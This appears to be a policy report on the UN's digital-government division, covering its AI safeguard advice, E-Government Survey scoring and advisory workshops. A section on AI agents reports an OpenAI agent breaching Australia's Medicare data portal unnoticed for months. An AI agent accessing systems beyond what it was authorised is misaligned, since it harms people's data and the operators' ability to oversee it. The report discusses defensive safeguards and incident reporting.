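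The right safeguards also depend on what the AI does. Vincenzo Aquaro, who heads the Division's Digital Government Branch, praises a Korean portal that can interpret a misspelled question from a 70-year-old and suggest suitable benefits. He adds in *Korea’s digital government leadership comes with global responsibility* (2026) that technology alone is not enough. A bad suggestion from the portal usually does less damage than a wrongly refused claim, but it is harder to notice because people cannot appeal over a benefit they never heard about. Korea's law has a category of "high-impact AI" for uses that need more care, but the Samarkand recommendations do not adopt this category. Under the recommendations, governments should consider how complex a task is when using agentic AI, but even a simple task, such as stopping a payment, can do a lot of harm.

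Bias, privacy, unequal access, job losses and missing skills get the most attention. Appeals, dependence on a supplier, what to do after an accident and the possibility of an AI system acting against its instructions get much less. One discussion in Samarkand mentioned systems "approaching superhuman intelligence", but the advice was to learn foresight and work with companies to get the most out of the systems.

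### AI agents and the Medicare breach

At the workshop, Watson Chua of Singapore's Government Technology Agency recommended using AI agents only when simpler AI will not do, because they are slower, more complex and harder to secure. The workshop's advice for ministries that do need an agent was to introduce it in phases, split its work into smaller tasks and test it at several levels. They should also adjust its permissions to the task, have people supervise it, and run it in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems.

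In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The Samarkand safeguards are relevant here, especially the sandbox and the limits on permissions, but they are written for an organisation that runs an agent. The agent that entered the portal was OpenAI's, so Australian officials could have followed all of Chua's advice in their own projects and still had the breach. They needed a portal that could keep out an unauthorised agent, and records that would reveal a break-in quickly.

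They also needed to hear about it sooner. The recommendations don't cover how to report incidents, including whom a company should call, how soon, and when a ministry should tell people that their data is at risk. These gaps are understandable because the workshop was held a year before the breach, but future courses should fill them.

The Division could do this with the foresight method it already teaches. Officials could imagine that a foreign company's AI agent has gained access to one of their own websites, then work out who would notice, who could shut off access and what they would tell the public. The exercise would take an afternoon and would help even a government that has no agents of its own.

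## Measuring governments' needs and advising countries

The Division advises a country only when its government asks, but its E-Government Survey assesses every country. The results show which countries lag behind and in which areas, so they are a natural starting point for advice.

### How the survey scores a country

UN DESA began the survey in 2001 and has published it every two years since 2008, according to China's Xinhua news agency (尚, 2026, *联合国调查：全球电子政务水平提升但地区差距明显*). The latest edition covers the 193 UN members and the State of Palestine.

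Each country gets a score from 0 to 1 on the E-Government Development Index (EGDI). In UN DESA's *E-Government Survey 2024* (2024), this score is the average of three other indices:

- The Online Service Index (OSI) covers which services a government offers online and how good they are.
- The Telecommunication Infrastructure Index (TII) covers basic conditions such as internet use. In 2026 UN DESA added digital identity checks and data exchange between agencies.
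- The Human Capital Index (HCI) covers literacy, school enrolment and years of schooling. Since 2024 it has also covered "e-government literacy", which means people's ability to use public services online and the support they get from the government.

All three count equally:

EGDI = (OSI + TII + HCI) ÷ 3

For example, UN DESA's *Republic of Korea* lists all of South Korea's scores for 2024. Their average is (1.0000 + 0.9917 + 0.9120) ÷ 3 = 0.9679, which put the country fourth.

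In 2026 South Korea came first in the UN's e-government assessment with 0.9794, ahead of Denmark (0.9777) and Singapore (0.9722), according to *UN 전자정부 평가 12년 만에 세계 1위 탈환⋯온라인서비스는 하락* (곽, 2026). Aquaro, whose branch of the Division works on digital government, gives South Korea's online service score as 0.9966.

| South Korea | 2024 score | 2024 rank | 2026 score | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
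| Online services | 1.0000 | 1 | 0.9966 | 4 |
| Telecommunications | 0.9917 | 6 | Not readily available | 5 |
| Human capital | 0.9120 | 17 | Not readily available | 11 |
| EGDI | 0.9679 | 4 | 0.9794 | 1 |

Under the formula, the three scores must add up to 3 × 0.9794 = 2.9382. Subtracting the known score of 0.9966 leaves 1.9416 for the two missing scores, telecommunications and human capital. Their average is therefore 0.9708, compared with 0.9518 in 2024. Even if Korea had a perfect 1 for telecommunications, its human capital score must have risen from 0.9120 to at least about 0.94.

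Korea therefore reached first place in a year when its online services slipped slightly. The margins at the top are also tiny. Denmark's three scores together were only about 0.005 lower than Korea's, so a ministry should not give much weight to a difference of one or two places.

### Problems with the index

Because the EGDI is an average, countries with very different problems can have the same score. Suppose one country scores 0.9 for online services but 0.3 for both telecommunications and human capital, while another scores 0.5 for all three. Both have an EGDI of 0.5. The first has good websites that few people can reach or use, so another portal would help it little, while the second needs to improve in all three areas. The three component scores are therefore a better guide to what help a country needs than its overall rank.

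A more serious objection is that much of the score has little to do with what a digital ministry does. Literacy and years of schooling change slowly, and a rich country with good schools has a head start. The case for including them is that the survey also looks at whether people can reach and use services, as 곽 explains. This is reasonable, since an online tax form is no use to someone who cannot read it. But it makes the EGDI partly a measure of general development, so a government can move up or down for reasons unrelated to anything a workshop on digital services could change.

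Scores are also hard to compare over time because UN DESA changes the method in each edition. It describes the changes as improvements, and they keep the index up to date, but they can alter a country's score even when the country has not changed. According to UN DESA, Korea's human capital score fell from 0.9929 in 2010 to 0.8795 in 2016. A change of method is the most likely explanation, since education in Korea almost certainly did not decline that much in six years. The items added in 2026 may have helped Korea a little, because it already had mobile identity cards and a system that lets agencies share a person's documents.

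Even a perfect score for online services would not measure how much people gain from them. Aquaro's article gives a more informative figure for Korea, where the government had reduced the paperwork for 1,658 services by October 2026. Counting the hours saved, or the people who received a benefit they would otherwise have missed, would be more informative still.

The Division also appears to have a conflict of interest, because it ranks the government that pays for its Incheon office. After Korea came first in 2026, its interior minister, Yun Ho-jung, said the country wanted to expand its AI and digital government services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Leads 2026 U.N. E-Government Survey After 12-Year Gap* (2026). The top ranking is useful for that. But Korea already ranked fifth in 2005, the year before the office opened, so the funding is a poor explanation for its high scores.

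### The 2026 results

UN DESA released the latest results on 19 November 2026. The global average rose from 0.6382 in 2024 to 0.6675, an increase of 4.6%, and every region improved, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026). Of the 35 countries that moved between the survey's four groups, 28 went up and seven went down. 尚 gives the size of each group:

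| Group | EGDI | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Above 0.75 | 84 |
| High | 0.50 to 0.75 | 67 |
| Medium | 0.25 to 0.50 | 33 |
| Low | Below 0.25 | 10 |

The least developed countries raised their average score by 16%, much faster than the world as a whole. Africa's average rose by 10.5%, but about 87% of Africans still live in countries that score below the global average.

Worldwide, 1.95 billion people live in countries below the average, 53.3 million more than in 2024. The average rose over that period, so a country that scored 0.65 in both years would have been above it in 2024 and below it in 2026, without its services getting any worse. Population growth in countries already below the average would also add to the number.

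The figure also depends heavily on a few large countries. According to the library record for UN DESA's *United Nations e-government survey 2024* (2024), the share of the world's population that was lagging behind fell from 45.0% in the previous edition to 22.4% in 2024. A fall that large in two years probably means that one or more very populous countries are no longer counted as lagging. The ten countries in the low group are a steadier guide to where help is most urgent.

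### AI in the survey

The 2024 edition came with a separate supplement on AI, UN DESA's *Addendum E-Government Survey 2024* (2024). It covers AI in public services and digital government, and names Canada, China, the EU's members, South Korea, Singapore and the United States among the countries leading in regulating and using AI. It also cites General Assembly resolution 78/311, on international cooperation to help countries use and manage AI. This resolution gives the Division's AI training a more specific basis than its older general mandate to improve administration.

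By 2026 UN DESA had turned its attention to AI agents. It now expects a shift towards "potentially agentic" administration, in which AI systems could coordinate work between offices and anticipate what people need. According to Xinhua, the survey's advice is that public officials must remain responsible for decisions. They need reliable data, cybersecurity, human oversight and safeguards that an auditor can check. UN DESA warns that without these, existing inequalities could grow into an "AI divide".

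The request for auditable safeguards is the most useful part of this advice. It is easy to claim that a human is in charge, but an auditor can check that claim against a log showing who approved a decision and how long they spent on it.

AI also counts towards a country's score, but apparently only as part of the Online Service Index. Aquaro says this index covers how governments deploy AI-enabled services and how they support people through events such as childbirth and retirement. It is unclear how many points AI is worth, or whether a government earns them for its safeguards as well as for the service. If only the service counts, a ministry could raise its score by launching a chatbot that gives wrong answers about benefits, which the Division's own advice warns against.

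The Digital Government Index of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, instead has a separate component for AI maturity. It assesses how well central governments are prepared to use AI "strategically and responsibly", according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*. Its questions include whether a country has a strategy for AI in government. A strategy on paper is weak evidence of good practice, but a separate score at least shows how a country is doing on AI. The UN could do the same for the many countries that the OECD does not cover.

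### How a request becomes a workshop

UN DESA's activity report *Capacity Development Snapshot 2023* (2024) has the most detailed figures readily available on the Division's advice to countries. UN member states make official requests, which staff enter in a department-wide database. The Division also sometimes works through regional bodies, such as the African Peer Review Mechanism, in which African governments review one another.

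In 2023 the Division worked on 51 requests, 24 of them new. It completed 27, was still considering 19, had three in progress, and had postponed or failed to fulfil the other two. Ten of the completed requests came from Asia and the Pacific, nine from Africa, five from the Americas and three from Europe and Central Asia.

It is unclear how the Division decides which governments to help first. The completed requests include work for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, two rich countries that now rank in the survey's top five. Nepal, Bhutan and Ethiopia were among those still waiting. Some governments may not have been ready, or richer ones may have shared the costs, but the list does not give reasons.

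Much of the money for advising countries comes from the Regular Programme of Technical Cooperation (RPTC), a part of the UN's regular budget for advice and training that governments ask for, so this work is vulnerable to UN budget cuts. The Division counted 28 requests under this programme in 2023 and completed 18 of them. Over 2022 and 2023, the programme paid for the response to 48 of the 81 requests it received. The Division also ran nine longer capacity-building projects in 2023.

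Interregional advisers, specialists who work with governments in different parts of the world, do some of the advising. The report names three of them. Other staff from the New York and Incheon offices also advise governments, and local partners help. For example, for a workshop in Pakistan in January 2023, both offices worked with the Civil Services Academy in Lahore and the UN Resident Coordinator's office, which coordinates UN agencies in the country.

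The Division usually helps governments through workshops. It held 30 in 2023, 27 of them in response to requests. Sixteen were in person, ten were online and four were hybrid. They ranged from a one-hour webinar on city websites in Brazil to four days on national planning in Mauritius. The Division also contributed to the analyses that UN country teams use for planning in 13 countries, including Cambodia, Chad and Namibia. This work gets less attention than the workshops but may matter more, since it can influence what other UN agencies do in a country for several years.

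### What countries received

The 2023 report briefly describes the result of each completed request. None of the 27 descriptions mentions AI. Most concern digital services, innovation, planning for the SDGs or how officials think about their work.

The closest to AI are three requests about data governance, the rules and institutions that decide who may collect, share and use a government's data. All three were assessments of what was already in place:

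- Cambodia brought officials and others together to discuss its data governance, identified gaps and agreed on steps towards using the UN DESA framework.
- Laos looked at its policies, institutions and processes, as well as data standards, security and digital identity, and received recommendations.
- Rwanda assessed the government's strengths and weaknesses and set out future actions with a timetable.

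A ministry that wants to use AI needs this groundwork. If two agencies record the same person under different names, an AI system that combines their files may wrongly refuse a claim. Rwanda's result is the most useful of the three because it has dates, so the government or the Division can check later which actions happened.

The Division reports on results by surveying participants, as it did after a workshop in Mauritius in February 2023. The Division and UNITAR, the UN's training institute, taught officials and university experts there to plan across ministries instead of one policy at a time. Of the 32 people who answered the survey, 77% said the information was new to them, 91% found it relevant to their job and 94% intended to apply it. These are good ratings, and the 77% is the most informative because a workshop has little value if it only repeats what participants already know.

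The same report lists three main results for Mauritius, each beginning with "at least 60%". One is that at least 60% of the senior leadership in the finance ministry's planning department is committed to promoting the new approach. Three identical round numbers look more like targets from the project plan than measurements. More concretely, one participant promised to ask the ministry's SDG coordinator to help fill out a readiness assessment.

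In Pakistan, 13 of the 16 people who answered the survey said they were very likely to use what they had learned, and some wanted more depth. With so few respondents, one person's answer changes the result by about six percentage points.

UN DESA has continued to cover data governance since then, including at a workshop in Mongolia in December 2024. An earlier request from Mongolia, in 2023, had led to training on national planning and a set of action plans. The Incheon office held a workshop on digitalisation in Solomon Islands in December 2025. Both workshops suit countries with small administrations, which need reliable data and basic online services before they need AI agents. It is hard to find out what either workshop led to.

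The 2026 workshop on AI governance in Hangzhou had about 20 participants, few enough to work on each country's own plans. But it is unclear which UN DESA division ran it, so the workshop is weak evidence that the Division has begun to advise countries on AI governance.

### Whether the advice changes anything

No public evaluation, by UN auditors or anyone else, seems to trace the Division's advice to a new law, strategy or service. The available evidence is mostly the Division's own account. In the 2023 report, the Division says it trained over 13,000 people and describes success stories from seven countries. Its own staff supplied these cases, so they can show what is possible but not how often it happens.

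Most results in the list of completed requests concern knowledge, such as officials having "enhanced" their skills or "improved" their understanding. A few are more concrete. Bolivia produced a road map for innovation and digital change, and Ecuador planned a web page to collect the laws on digital government. Namibia's result is probably the strongest, because its government committed to using CLEWS, a method for modelling climate, land, energy and water together, in its next national development plan. The University of Namibia also agreed to create a CLEWS laboratory. The government's commitment could still lapse, and it has nothing to do with AI.

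It is hard to tell from the E-Government Survey whether the Division's advice works. In 2023 the Division helped to draw up a list of quick improvements to online participation in Dubai, and provided Saudi Arabia with training in local e-government. Three years later, Dubai and Riyadh were among six cities that shared the top score in the survey's separate index of city services. But both cities have plenty of money for digital services and may have done just as well without the Division. The Division also designed the index. If its advice follows the index closely, a city can gain points by adding the features that the index counts, whether or not residents find them useful.

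The Division could make a fairer comparison with information it already has. It could compare how online service scores changed between 2022 and 2026 in the countries whose requests it completed in 2023 and in those it left waiting. All of these countries asked for help, so they are more alike than countries that asked and countries that never did. The comparison could not prove that the advice worked, because the groups are small and the Division may have helped the best-prepared governments first. But if the countries that waited improved just as much, the Division would have good reason to rethink its workshops.
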